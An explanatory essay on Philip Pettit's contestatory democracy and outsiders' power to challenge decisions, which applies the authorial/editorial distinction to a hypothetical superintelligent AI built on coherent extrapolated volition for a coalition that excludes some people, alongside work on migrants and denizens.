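# Contestatory democracy and the right of outsiders to challenge decisions they did not make

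## Domination, two kinds of democratic power, and whose wishes an AI extrapolates

Contestatory democracy is the theory that a people controls its government both by choosing who governs and by challenging the government's decisions. The philosopher Philip Pettit developed it within republicanism, a political tradition dating back to ancient Rome that understands freedom as having no master. Citizens of an ordinary democracy hold both powers. An outsider, someone who is bound or affected by a decision but has no share in making it, may hold only the power to challenge it, or neither power. A foreign resident who pays local taxes but cannot vote on them is an outsider, and so is a farmer downstream of another country's dam. States and companies sometimes give outsiders a right to object to decisions, appeal them or block them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a right can make outsiders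 free.

The same problem arises on the largest scale in coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) should act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Whoever built the AI would have to choose whose wishes to consult, and could leave people out.

### Freedom and the kindly master

Republicans think that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with their choices. They disagree with a familiar view, which Isaiah Berlin traced to Hobbes, Bentham and Mill, that people are free to the extent that others leave them alone. In Persuasion's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Pettit describes a slave whose master is gentle, and so gullible that the slave can nearly always get his own way. The man is still a slave, because everything he does depends on his master's permission.

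The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes some odd results of equating freedom with non-interference. The slave of a kindly master counts as freer than the slave of a brutal one. A slave who learns to read his master's moods, and so escapes the whip more often, becomes freer although nothing about his position has changed. Most people would agree that these slaves are better off, but far fewer would call them more free.

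Whole peoples can be in the same position. A colony that its rulers neglect suffers little interference, and may suffer more after independence if its own government is more active. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but also declared its right to tax them as it wished. Parliament had acted as a kindly boss, as Pettit puts it in the Persuasion interview, but it had kept its power over the colonies. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that the power which could make the colonists pay one penny could also take "the last penny they have".

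*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives the most recent definitions. One agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, for instance), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Domination requires only the power to interfere at will, or more or less at will. An employer who could dismiss a worker for speaking about politics dominates her even if the employer lets her speak. Pettit considers domination a serious complaint only when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for a good life in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving home or getting hold of material resources. On his test, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

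The employer must know of their power over the worker to dominate her, but she need not know of it. The dominating party need not be one person, because Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably pursues a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its own representation of them. His examples include a local council and a team of lifesavers, and a superintelligent AI would also qualify. He also distinguishes a power that some agent has from a power that some agent might acquire. If strangers could band together against you but haven't, you are at risk of domination, but they do not dominate you now. By that reasoning, a proposed AI that hasn't been built dominates nobody, while a running AI with the means to reorder people's lives might dominate everyone within its reach.

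Interference does not dominate when the person subject to it controls it. Pettit's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, is Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her pleas, he frustrates her, but he is following her instructions. Republicans disagree about what control requires in politics. Some think effective rules that everybody knows are enough. Pettit and others require that the people who live under a power control it themselves, directly or indirectly. This disagreement matters a great deal for outsiders, because good rules can bind a power in which outsiders have no say.

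Critics suspect that "non-domination" is just an obscure name for secure non-interference, and that a kindly master is worrying only because he might stop being kind. Republicans reply that interference can be made unlikely either by improving the master's character or by reducing his power over others, and that only reducing his power makes anyone free. Freedom in this sense comes in degrees, so a protection can reduce someone's domination without ending it.

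### Making a decision and challenging it

Suppose a town council decides to build a prison beside a residential street. The townspeople elected the council and can replace it at the next election, so they have authorial power, which is a share in making decisions, whether by proposing them, voting on them or choosing those who do. A family on the street can also take the council to court, and if they win, the council must change or drop its plan. The family therefore has editorial power, which is the power to challenge a decision that others have made and have it amended or rejected. Contestation is the use of editorial power, through courts, complaints bodies, vetoes, consultation or protest.

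The labels come from Pettit's (2002) *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, which compares the people to both the writers and the editors of a newspaper. Writers produce the articles. Editors send them back or turn them down, and influence what the writers submit even when they do neither. The people act collectively as authors through elections, and individuals or groups act as editors when they object to a particular measure. Pettit wants a democracy to have both dimensions.

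In practice, a person can have one power without the other. A foreign tenant on the same street cannot vote for the council, but the law may still let her challenge the prison in court. She would then have editorial power over the decision without authorial power.

### What people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces its proposal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B.

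A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want after improvements of this sort. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, lists three: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge with somewhat more self-control. The third can overturn a settled decision. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and gives a public-spirited reason. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Killing Steve is therefore not part of Fred's volition, even though he has decided to do it.

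The further an extrapolation of a person's wishes goes, the less that person may recognise the result. Fred would agree with a short extrapolation as soon as somebody explained it to him, but he would find a long one incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people should not go beyond short extrapolations with one another, and he would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He argues that an AI calls for different precautions.

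Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the procedure to humankind. The AI would model people's minds, work out what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", allow for how they would influence one another, and act where the results agree. In Arbital's illustration, nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but people would not agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first and stay out of the second. The strength and clarity of people's wishes also count. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. He also thought that preventing something should take less agreement than steering everyone towards something specific. He meant CEV as a starting procedure, which the extrapolated wishes could rewrite or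 replace.

### Who is left out

The people whose wishes go into the procedure form the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky's base is humanity "as they exist today", which he defends as fair and easy to agree on. According to Arbital, this includes young children and tribes who have never heard of AI. But it leaves out the dead, people not yet born, and all other animals. Chimpanzees would be included only if the extrapolated majority chose to admit them in a later round.

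Builders could instead include only those who contributed to the project, or only the citizens of certain countries. A reader's comment on the Arbital article lists other candidates, including every human who has ever lived, every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, and the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter also imagines a rich claimant who proposes weighting people by their present influence, and finds none of these options so obviously right that its supporters could silence everyone else.

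Someone can also enter the base and later lose her place in it. Arbital describes a safeguard in case most people's extrapolated wishes turn out to be monstrous. The result for everyone would be accepted or rejected according to the contributors' own extrapolated wishes. If it was rejected, the AI would extrapolate the wishes of all living humans again, leaving out any part of their decision-making that would act alone and without care for others if it had unchecked power. The new result would face the same test, and a second rejection would shut the AI down. The filter removes parts of people's decision-making rather than named individuals, but anyone whose decision-making was entirely ruthless would lose all influence. Yudkowsky concedes another danger, that an extrapolated 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, which he calls "a real possibility".

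A right to challenge decisions would do little directly for many of those outside the base. The dead cannot appeal, and animals and future generations would need somebody to appeal for them. The clearest test case is a living adult outside the base, who could use any right she was given.

### The coalition and the fisher

Any such test has to be hypothetical, because no developer has deployed an AI that takes its goals from CEV. Arbital advises against CEV as the target for a first advanced AI because it considers CEV too complicated to get right on the first attempt. Recent writers on AI alignment, the work of giving AI systems suitable goals, are mostly wary of it. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem" before anyone can say what the AI should do. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as a historical precursor and does not assume that human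 flourishing has a single coherent endpoint. Developers today shape their systems more directly. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document that describes the values and behaviour the company intends for them.

Suppose a coalition of countries with six billion inhabitants builds a superintelligent AI and bases its goals on the extrapolated wishes of those six billion. The AI acts on the whole world, including the two billion people outside the coalition. One of them is a fisher who works a small boat close to shore. The AI might close her fishing ground so that stocks recover, build a port on the beach where she lands her catch, or leave her alone.

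Six billion people who knew more and understood themselves better might well wish the fisher good fortune, and in this case, the most favourable to the coalition, the AI would treat her generously. If freedom is non-interference, she has nothing to complain of while this lasts. On the republican view she looks much like the slave of the kindly master, since her living depends on a power that she does not control. The comparison is imperfect because a master can change his mind at any time, whereas the AI's treatment of her follows from a fixed procedure, and one might doubt that such an AI can interfere "at will". But the procedure depends on other people's wishes and not on hers, and republicans aim to reduce a master's power however good his character.

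The six billion themselves have a peculiar kind of authorial power, since they never vote and the AI instead calculates what they would want. Any of them could object to an action and learn that it followed from her own extrapolated wishes. Berlin feared something close to this when he warned against rulers who coerce people in the name of what they "truly" will. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over once people had grown wise enough for it, but until then the closest thing to a vote in the design is being included in the base.

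The coalition could offer the fisher any of these:

- Nothing. The AI acts and she lives with the consequences.
- A hearing. The AI, or an office of the coalition, must listen to her before it acts, and may then do as it had planned.
- An appeal. She can take a decision to another body, which can amend or reverse it if the decision fails some standard.
- A veto over how the AI treats her. She can block an action without persuading anyone, and the default, meaning whatever happens once she has blocked it, takes effect.
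- A full place in the extrapolation base, where the AI extrapolates her wishes together with those of the six billion.

The appeal and the veto are both forms of editorial power. A bare hearing is not, because challengers in Pettit's sense must have some prospect of getting a decision changed. Only a place in the base would give the fisher a share in setting the AI's goals, but it is not clearly the strongest option. A veto lets her stop something on her own, while in the base she is one person among more than six billion, and her wishes might never change the outcome.

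A protection short of a full place in the base would end her domination only if it gave her enough control over the AI's power to interfere in her life that she no longer depended on the goodwill of the six billion. Her prosperity would not show that she had this control, since a kindly master's slave may prosper too.

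## The case that a power to challenge protects people

Pettit thinks an elected government can still treat some of its people as a master would, so he sees a right to challenge decisions as more than a poor substitute for a share in making them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he proposed a democracy whose government faces systematic contestation, and his later papers explain how contestation would protect people.

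### Shared reasons instead of a shared will

Pettit thinks the purpose of popular control is to make government act on public reasons. These are the considerations that everyone in a community accepts, and expects everyone else to accept, as relevant to its common decisions, so a speaker can appeal to them without first defending their relevance. On a familiar view, by contrast, democracy lets a people impose its collective will, much as an autonomous person lives by her own decisions.

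In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit describes what counts as a public reason. Some public reasons are neutral, such as the general prosperity of the society or the assurance that nobody enjoys a special privilege. Others are complaints from particular groups that everyone else can accept as reasonable, for instance that a measure would make life difficult for the poor, an ethnic minority or people in the countryside. A public reason can concern very few people. Pettit excludes claims such as "This would give my group an advantage over yours" and appeals to an ideal that only some people hold.

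*The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy* (Pettit, 2024) argues that people who disagree about politics can still share reasons that they all recognise as relevant. It gives the example of strangers on a beach who decide to form a human chain to reach a swimmer in trouble. Some want to tie the chain together with a rope, others think a rope would hamper it, and they also argue about who should stand at the front. They disagree about what is true and how much it matters, but rarely about what is relevant, because nobody gains by offering a reason that the others could not accept as relevant. Even if they fail to agree, they learn which considerations they all recognise. The process breaks down if the tallest man says he will help only if he gets the front place and the glory, because he is then bargaining with the others instead of reasoning with them. Politics involves far more bargaining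 than a beach rescue, so the example shows that shared reasons can survive disagreement but not that they usually govern decisions.

Pettit accepts that shared reasons often leave a question open. He thinks they can then support a fair way of settling it, such as a majority vote, an impartial umpire or a lottery. A law may therefore rest on shared reasons indirectly, through the procedure that produced it.

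Pettit (2024) also doubts that there is a collective will to impose. In *Dispersing Power within the State*, he calls the will of the people a myth, because the same voters will appear to want different things under different electoral rules or district boundaries. Their collective preferences may even be circular. If one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, there is no option that they collectively want.

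### Two kinds of mistake

A government that ought to follow public reasons can fail by missing a policy that those reasons support (a false negative) or by adopting one that they do not support (a false positive). A town council makes the first mistake if it never considers building a clinic the town badly needs, and the second if it puts a prison on a particular street because the councillors own land everywhere else.

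Elections mainly guard against false negatives, which are failures to adopt policies that people would have reason to welcome. Politicians who compete for votes have a motive to look for such policies, and the opposition and the prospect of the next election push the winners to carry out what they promised. Elections are less effective against false positives, which are policies that serve some people's interests rather than the common good. A majority can vote for its own advantage at the expense of everyone else, and insiders with office, money or connections can slip their interests into policy where voters will not notice. Elections can even encourage false positives. For example, a government that needs to hold a marginal constituency has a reason to spend money there whether or not the common good requires it.

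Pettit therefore wants a second safeguard. Anyone who believes that a decision serves a sectional interest must be able to argue, "with some prospect of success", that public reasons do not support it and that the government should amend or reject it. He compares the arrangement to evolution, in which politicians supply proposals as mutations supply new variants, and challengers test those proposals much as the environment eliminates most variants.

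The comparison with authors and editors rests on this difference in purpose, since an author worries about missing a good idea and an editor about letting a bad one through. The two jobs can overlap in practice. Newspaper editors negotiate over changes until they look like co-authors, and a tribunal that hears complaints may end up suggesting policy. Pettit even allows that the forums for bringing challenges might become more influential than the legislature.

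The idea is old. The Roman tribunes could veto official acts, and James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English republican, proposed that a small senate should draft measures for a larger popular assembly to accept or reject. The radical writer John Trenchard went further in the eighteenth century, writing that "only the Checks put upon Magistrates make Nations free".

### Acting alone

People hold authorial power collectively. No single voter can elect a government, and a minority that makes up a tenth of the population may vote in every election for a century without changing a result. But one person or group can use editorial power without the agreement of the rest. The family beside the planned prison needs a good argument and an impartial body that will hear it, but does not have to persuade most of the town.

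The power to challenge decisions is attractive for minorities because their chances before an impartial court don't depend on their size. If everyone votes for their own group, a tenth of the voters will lose to the other nine tenths, but the same minority can win in court if its complaint is sound.

The theory itself implies limits to this protection. A challenge succeeds only if it appeals to considerations that everybody else already recognises. A religious minority could object that a law burdens it more than others, but could not expect to win by showing that the law offends its faith. Contestation also does little for a group that wants the government to do something new. The family may stop the prison, but it cannot use the same right to put a clinic on the council's agenda and get it built.

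### Control without intervention

Most people never take their government to court, but Pettit argues that they can still have editorial power over it. He compares them to a newspaper editor, who controls the paper in three ways, only one of which involves changing anything.

An editor has *interventional control* when she rejects an article, rewrites it or sends it back. The family has the same control if it sues and the council has to move the prison. The editor has *inhibitory control* when writers anticipate her objections and censor themselves. If the council's planners drop the site from their list because they expect the residents to sue, the family has influenced the decision without doing anything. The editor has *virtual control* over an article she reads, likes and prints unaltered. She could have stopped it, so she shares responsibility for it with its author. If residents could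 have challenged a new library but chose not to, they have virtual control over the decision to build it.

Virtual control is the hardest of the three to accept, because it seems to credit people with power over events that they did not affect. Pettit holds that people control a decision to the extent that the government would have acted differently if their views had been different, which can be true even when they do nothing. He compares this to a commuter who drives home out of habit. She isn't thinking about the route, but she would start to if she took a wrong turn, so her judgement still controls where she goes.

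The idea also fits the republican account of domination. A kindly master has virtual control over his slave's life because he could step in whenever something displeased him. If people can similarly stop their government, it acts with their permission, even in years when they do not intervene.

But the absence of a challenge is evidence of control only if people could have made one. Pettit attributes virtual control to people who are "manifestly able" to intervene but hold back because they are more or less content. If a lawsuit would cost the family more than its house is worth, its failure to sue doesn't show whether it is content, and the planners have little reason to worry. Counting lawsuits won't show whether people have control, because a country may have few challenges either because its government is careful or because its people are afraid.

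### Ways to react and ways to prevent

Contestation is reactive when people respond to a decision or officials fear that they will. It can also be proactive, when standing rules prevent decisions that people would have good reason to challenge.

People can react formally through courts, administrative tribunals, human rights commissions and ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies. Less formally, they can express public opinion through letters, demonstrations, civil disobedience and, at the extreme, open resistance. Pettit cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who traced reforms of factories and emigrant ships in Victorian Britain to cycles of scandal, public outrage and official response. MacDonagh thought governments had acted because they feared the public, not because voters had elected reformers. The example does not fit Pettit's division of labour, since here popular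 anger led governments to policies they had missed. People can also react through representatives. Opposition parties have a motive to expose decisions that favour a sectional interest, and so do groups that campaign on the environment, health or consumer rights. Pettit thinks the campaign groups are probably more important than the opposition parties.

Editors save themselves trouble by giving writers a style guide and asking them to check difficult points in advance. Pettit divides the political equivalents of these measures into three kinds.

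*Constitutional* constraints forbid in advance what people would certainly and reasonably contest. Examples include a bill of rights and a rule that two houses must pass every law. An independent court must still enforce these constraints.

*Depoliticizing* measures give a decision to appointed officials when elected politicians would face too strong a temptation. Electoral commissions draw constituency boundaries in many countries because legislators would draw them to suit themselves, and central banks set interest rates because voters would press politicians to favour the short term. Pettit would extend the method to criminal sentencing. In the 1988 American presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a terrible crime committed by a prisoner on state furlough. Massachusetts had lighter sentences than most states and its crime figures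 compared well with theirs, but the single case was far more vivid than the statistics. Pettit proposes that a commission of experts and representatives of the public set sentencing guidelines by their overall costs and benefits, with parliament keeping ultimate control.

*Consultative* measures require a government to ask people before it decides. Objections are easier to meet while a plan is still a draft. But well-organised lobbies tend to dominate consultations, so Pettit recommends the deliberative opinion poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin invented. The organisers choose perhaps three hundred people at random, give them time to discuss the question and gather information, and then poll their views.

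Depoliticizing is the least obvious of these measures. When a central bank sets interest rates, no member of the public has challenged anything, and the people have lost whatever direct influence they had through their representatives. Pettit counts the arrangement as editorial because it removes a cause of justified complaint. This justification holds only if the appointees are better guided by public reasons than the politicians were, and if others can still hold them to account. He leaves open how far depoliticizing should go.

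### A vote that nobody can answer for

People can contest a decision by argument only if the decision-maker has reasons for it. Pettit thinks government by referendum would not meet this requirement even if every voter reasoned perfectly.

He demonstrates the problem with three voters and three linked propositions, labelled *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and *q*. Suppose the town has built its prison, *p* means "the prison has harmed the family next door" and *q* means "the town should compensate the family". Then "if *p* then *q*" means "if the prison has harmed the family, the town should compensate it". The three people vote as follows, and the majority decides each question separately.

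| | *p*: the prison has harmed the family | If *p*, then *q*: if so, the town should compensate it | *q*: the town should compensate the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent. A thinks the prison has done harm but that such harm doesn't call for compensation. B thinks such harm would call for compensation but that none has occurred. C accepts both premises and concludes that compensation is due. Yet the town as a whole has declared that the prison harmed the family, that it should pay if so, and that it should not pay.

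The problem would remain even with better voters. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can guarantee a consistent result if it must handle every possible combination of consistent individual views, make nobody a dictator, and treat the issues even-handedly, never letting the answer to one fix the answer to another. A group can guarantee consistency only by relaxing one of these conditions. It might let its answers on *p* and "if *p* then *q*" determine its answer on *q*, or ask some members to reconsider their views.

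A committee can do this because its members can notice the contradiction and meet to repair it. Pettit argues that a whole people cannot, since it is too large and loosely organised and its membership changes all the time. The family in the example has an excellent argument for compensation but no one to put it to, because every voter can truthfully reply that her own answers were consistent. A government run this way would be "as capricious as the wind and the weather", and people could not contest its decisions by argument. An official body that interpreted the results would restore consistency, but it would hold much of the power that referendums were supposed to give the people.

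Pettit concludes that the people should exercise authorial power mainly through representatives. A governing party in a British-style parliament looks foolish if its laws contradict one another, so it has a reason to keep them consistent. Members of the United States Congress face weaker party discipline, but they know that the Supreme Court will interpret their laws as if a single rational mind had written them. If they leave too many contradictions, they give the judges more discretion.

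The argument is strong against replacing a legislature with continuous referendums, but weaker against holding occasional ones. The table proves that inconsistency can happen but does not show how often it does. Legislatures also vote by majority, so their only advantage is that they can correct themselves. Pettit grants that representatives often fail to be rational, and he accepts occasional referendums that leave representative control intact. More recently, in *Dispersing Power within the State*, he has given referendums a larger part, suggesting that citizens could control the constitution itself by initiating referendums on it, with safeguards against lobbies.

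### Three preconditions

Pettit says that people can contest decisions by argument, as opposed to force or defiance, only where three conditions hold.

- **Shared reasons.** The community must have a stock of considerations that all sides accept as relevant. In practice this requires an established tradition of public debate.
- **Transparency.** People must generally be able to see what the government is doing and how it justifies its actions by those considerations. A law might require officials to put their reasons on record.
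- **Trusted impartial forums.** Different groups must agree on procedures for hearing challenges, and must be confident that good challenges will succeed and bad ones will fail.

A challenger needs shared reasons to appeal to and enough transparency to tell whether she has grounds for complaint. Street protest requires a different kind of trust, since protesters have to be confident that officials will resign or change course once it becomes common belief that they acted on improper grounds.

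Pettit draws some evidence for the third condition from the psychologist Tom Tyler and his associates, who found that people's contentment with adjudication depends on whether they think the process is impartial, not on whether they like the result. This suggests that losers can accept a fair hearing, which any system of challenge needs. It doesn't show that the forums people trust are impartial, and a biased court with a good reputation would satisfy litigants without protecting them. It is harder to say whether an AI could meet the three conditions, since Pettit had human officials in mind.

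### Many channels

Pettit now describes democracy as "polycentric", meaning that many bodies hold power and the people influence them through many channels. This broader account keeps the older contrast between elections and challenges. In *Democracy*, a lecture handout, Pettit (2024) points out that the ancient Greeks regarded Athens as a model democracy because ordinary people had power over those in office, even though the city held hardly any elections and filled most offices by lot.

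The handout sorts the channels into three groups. *Disciplinary* devices constrain government from within, and include independent courts, constitutional rights and a professional civil service. *Contestatory* devices let citizens or their proxies object, through the media, the courts, street protests, campaign groups or inspectorates. *Selectional* devices determine who holds office, through elections for legislators and regulated appointments for judges or central bankers. A year later, in *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025), Pettit moved many of the disciplinary devices into a preliminary stage that makes a government controllable. Citizens then control it through contestation and selection.

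He also offers a test of whether the control is good enough. When a decision goes against someone, she should have reason to think it was just tough luck. Suppose the town needs a prison, compares every site by published criteria, hears the objections and chooses the family's street. The family can still see the result as a fair way of settling rival claims, including its own. If the council chose the street because its residents are unpopular, the family cannot put the decision down to luck and has good reason to resent it as the work of a hostile will. The test tolerates bad outcomes and some official discretion. It also explains how contestation can reduce domination without giving each person control over the result, which no one could have in a society of equals.

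Populists object that nobody elected these bodies. Pettit replies that elections are not the only means of popular control. People can influence an appointed official by challenging the appointment, taking the official to court, or relying on another authority to keep watch. Thomas Hobbes raised an older objection, that divided powers destroy one another. Pettit takes it seriously because of the gridlock in the United States, where a lobby may need to win over only a few legislators, sometimes just one, to defeat a measure. He contrasts this with Australia, where the government falls if the legislators who put the prime minister in power withdraw their support. Those legislators have to stick together, so a lobby must persuade a whole party or a minister. Pettit offers part of this explanation tentatively and says that it needs empirical testing. If he is right, the number of people who can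 block a decision matters as much as whether anyone can. Each additional power to block makes false positives less likely and false negatives more likely.

### A power for people who also vote

Pettit designed editorial power for citizens who also hold authorial power. His test of adequate control refers to citizens with equal access to the whole system, and his answer to the populists keeps the ballot and adds other channels to it. He did not design editorial power for people like the foreign tenant on the family's street, who can sue the council but cannot vote it out.

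The two powers also support each other. In Pettit's account, elections help prevent a dynasty or clique from taking over, and they commit rival politicians in practice to freedom of speech, association and information, because each side needs these freedoms to campaign. Challengers need the same freedoms, so someone who can challenge but not vote benefits from protections that other people's votes help to maintain. The fisher outside the coalition would be in that position if she received only a right of appeal. Her right might be genuine, and she might win her appeal, but she would have no vote or other say in whether the tribunal still existed the next time she needed it.

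## The case for giving outsiders a challenge and members a vote

Unelected appointees run most international organisations. They include European commissioners, United Nations diplomats, judges on international courts and the regulators of world trade and finance, and critics complain that they form a new oligarchy. In 2002 Pettit answered the critics with his distinction between authorial and editorial power. He defended bodies that people could challenge but not elect, which was a step towards giving the two powers to different people.

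### International bodies without elections

Pettit grants that leaving an organisation is so hard that a government which joins also binds its successors, so he does not rely on the usual reassurance that a country can always withdraw. If democracy consisted only of elections, the treaty would look like a contract into slavery.

He argues instead that elections matter less in international bodies than within states, because these bodies can secure the same benefits in other ways. Governments that set up such a body already have good reason to look for projects that benefit them all. Limited terms of office stop a clique of officials from settling into power, and challenges can then keep the officials to their task.

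He also thinks the prospects for challenge are good, and sometimes better than within a state. The founding governments can write down the body's purpose, which gives challengers the shared reasons they need. They can also insist on openness and design a fair procedure for complaints. Because these governments are few and powerful, they can demand these things more effectively than citizens can of a state. People can then appeal directly, or a government or campaign group can take up their cause.

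Finally, Pettit argues that international bodies can improve democracy inside a country. Until the mid-1990s Tasmania kept laws that discriminated against homosexuals, apparently with majority support. Australia had signed a United Nations convention prohibiting such discrimination, which gave the federal government the legal power to overrule the Tasmanian parliament. The convention helped the minority overcome laws it could not change within Tasmania.

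The example is persuasive, but gay Tasmanians were not outsiders. They could vote in both Tasmanian and Australian elections, and an elected government acted for them. Pettit's wider argument also depends on elected governments. He expects them to defend their people against international bodies because parliaments and the press will hold them to account if they don't. Someone with no authorial power over an international body still has some over the government that represents her there. Pettit also limits his optimism to bodies that no country or group of countries dominates. An AI that served one coalition's wishes would not meet that condition.

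### Three claims on a democracy

In *Democratic inclusion*, Bauböck (2018) goes further and assigns different powers to different groups. He asks who can claim a place in the demos, the people who hold authorial power in a polity (a self-governing community such as a state or a city). Philosophers had mostly treated the answers as rivals. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and Robert Goodin concludes that nearly everyone in the world should have a vote. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone bound or coerced by a decision should have a say in it. Bauböck keeps both principles but adds a third to decide who votes.

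| Ground of the claim | Who can make it | What they can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Affected interests | Anyone whose interests a decision actually affects, on either side of the border | That decision-makers hear and consider those interests before they decide |
| Subjection to coercion | Anyone under a government's jurisdiction | Equal protection of their rights and freedoms, and a right to contest the government's decisions |
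| A stake in membership | Anyone whose autonomy and well-being depend on the polity's self-government and flourishing | Citizenship, which for adults normally includes the vote |

Suppose a government wants to build a nuclear power plant near its border. People on the other side can demand a hearing because the plant puts them at risk too. Bauböck would even accept a referendum in both countries that required a majority in each, although he expects little political support for the idea. The neighbours could then veto the plant, but they would remain a separate people because they could not put proposals on the first country's agenda. He considers setting the agenda the core power of a self-governing people and reserves it for members. Outsiders can therefore have strong power to block a decision without belonging to the demos.

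A foreign worker who lives beside the plant must also obey the country's laws. Here Bauböck explicitly borrows Pettit's distinction. He argues that people coerced by a government must be able to contest its decisions, since otherwise they could only trust it to respect their rights. But he denies that being subject to its laws also gives them a claim to join the electorate. His example is the Fourteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution, which first defines who is a citizen and then guarantees due process and equal protection to every "person".

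One reason for separating the claims is that combining them seems circular. An elected government gets its authority from a people, so its rule over someone can hardly make her a member of that people. Bauböck's other reason comes from conquest and empire. France treated Algeria as part of its own territory until 1962. If subjection gave people a claim to membership, the Algerians would have had a claim to equal French citizenship instead of independence. Likewise, when the United States occupied Germany after the Second World War, it had to treat Germans with equal respect, and above all to respect their right to govern themselves, but it did not have to make them American voters.

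Bauböck thinks a government can give people hearings, rights and ways to challenge its decisions without being democratic. He imagines an enlightened monarch who appoints a government that considers every affected interest, protects everyone's rights, submits to independent courts and allows protest. Everyone could be heard and could contest decisions, yet Bauböck finds the arrangement deeply degrading because it treats adults as if they were children.

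The foreign worker differs from the monarch's subjects because she can have authorial power somewhere. Bauböck's theory assumes a world of many polities, and he calls belonging to none of them "a condition of extreme precariousness". In his view, the worker should also be able to become a citizen if she wishes, once she has lived in the country long enough to have a stake in its future. He thinks cities should go further and automatically count every resident as a citizen.

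### Rules that bind people at the border

Immigration rules are a good test of this division of powers because they bind people who have no vote on them. Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist, argues that a state's border laws coerce all foreigners, so the state must justify those laws in democratic forums where foreigners can take part. David Miller replies that a border closes off only one option and coerces only the people who try to cross it.

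Honohan (2014), in *Domination and migration*, takes a position between them. She argues that border rules can dominate even people who never apply to enter, because they too live under the threat of exclusion. People choose careers, learn languages and marry without affection in the hope of admission. She cites a 2013 report that up to 90 per cent of men aged 18 to 35 in a Senegalese survey would have migrated if they had had the papers. The domination varies in degree. An American who doesn't want to live in Finland suffers little from Finnish border rules, but a poor country's citizens may depend on richer economies they are not allowed to enter.

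Honohan concludes that foreigners should be able to contest immigration rules, but she does not conclude that states must open their borders or justify their policies democratically to everyone. She argues that states should write their criteria into law and leave officials less discretion. An international authority, similar to the UN's refugee agency but with greater powers, should hear challenges to the laws as well as to individual refusals. She leaves open how much part foreigners should have in making the laws. Her proposal comes close to giving outsiders editorial power, and she defends it because it would reduce their domination without ending it.

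Honohan argues that people who have settled in a country need a place in the demos as well as the protection a tourist needs. In her response to Bauböck, printed in the same volume, she says that living under a common authority for years makes people dependent on one another, and that they can manage this dependence only by making decisions together. She would even make citizenship compulsory for long-term residents, while Bauböck would let them choose.

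Her reply also weakens the argument from Algeria. Algerians lived under French rule differently from people in France, and their lives were bound up mainly with one another's. Their subjection could therefore make them a people with a claim to govern itself without making them part of the French demos. If she is right, long subjection can ground a claim to authorial power after all, though not always in the ruling state.

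### Can a second country replace the vote?

A denizen is a long-term resident of a state who is not its citizen. Denmark and Switzerland give denizens some political rights fairly soon, such as a vote in local elections, but make citizenship very hard to get. Canada gives them no vote but encourages them to become citizens. Many political philosophers accept only the Canadian approach. Michael Walzer compared permanently excluded guest workers to the metics of ancient Athens, foreigners who lived and worked in the city without political rights, and insisted that democracies open their politics equally to everyone who lives and works under their laws.

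Suzanne Bloks and Daniel Häuser (2024) disagree in *Denizenship and democratic equality*, arguing that some denizens can be as free as citizens without equal political rights because they are citizens of another country. They build their theory on a suggestion from Walzer himself that treaties between host and home countries might let a guest's original citizenship protect him, as it never protected the metics.

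Their argument relies on an analysis of domination that Meghan Benton has applied to denizens. A person is dominated when she depends on a relationship in which someone holds power over her without having to answer for it. She therefore becomes less dominated if she depends less on the relationship or if whoever holds the power becomes more accountable. Benton observes, for example, that citizens whose country forbids them to emigrate are more exposed to abuse than citizens who are allowed to leave.

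Bloks (2024) argues more fully in her doctoral thesis, *Democratic Boundary Problems*, that a second citizenship can help denizens in both ways. It makes a denizen less dependent on the host state because her own country must let her return. A citizen with only one passport has no other country that must admit her. It also puts pressure on the host state, since the home government can protest, lobby or threaten to retaliate. When a court in Singapore sentenced the American Michael Fay to corporal punishment, the United States intervened and obtained a lighter sentence. Governments have more reason to intervene if citizens abroad can still vote at home, as most democracies allow. Denizens with scarce skills can also gain influence by threatening to leave.

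Bloks and Häuser add that denizens usually owe the host state less than citizens do, since they don't have to serve on juries or in its army. They also point out that democracies already give some people, such as judges who review laws, more political power than ordinary voters. That inequality can be justified if it protects minorities and so makes everyone's freedom more equal. Unequal political rights for denizens might likewise be compatible with equal freedom.

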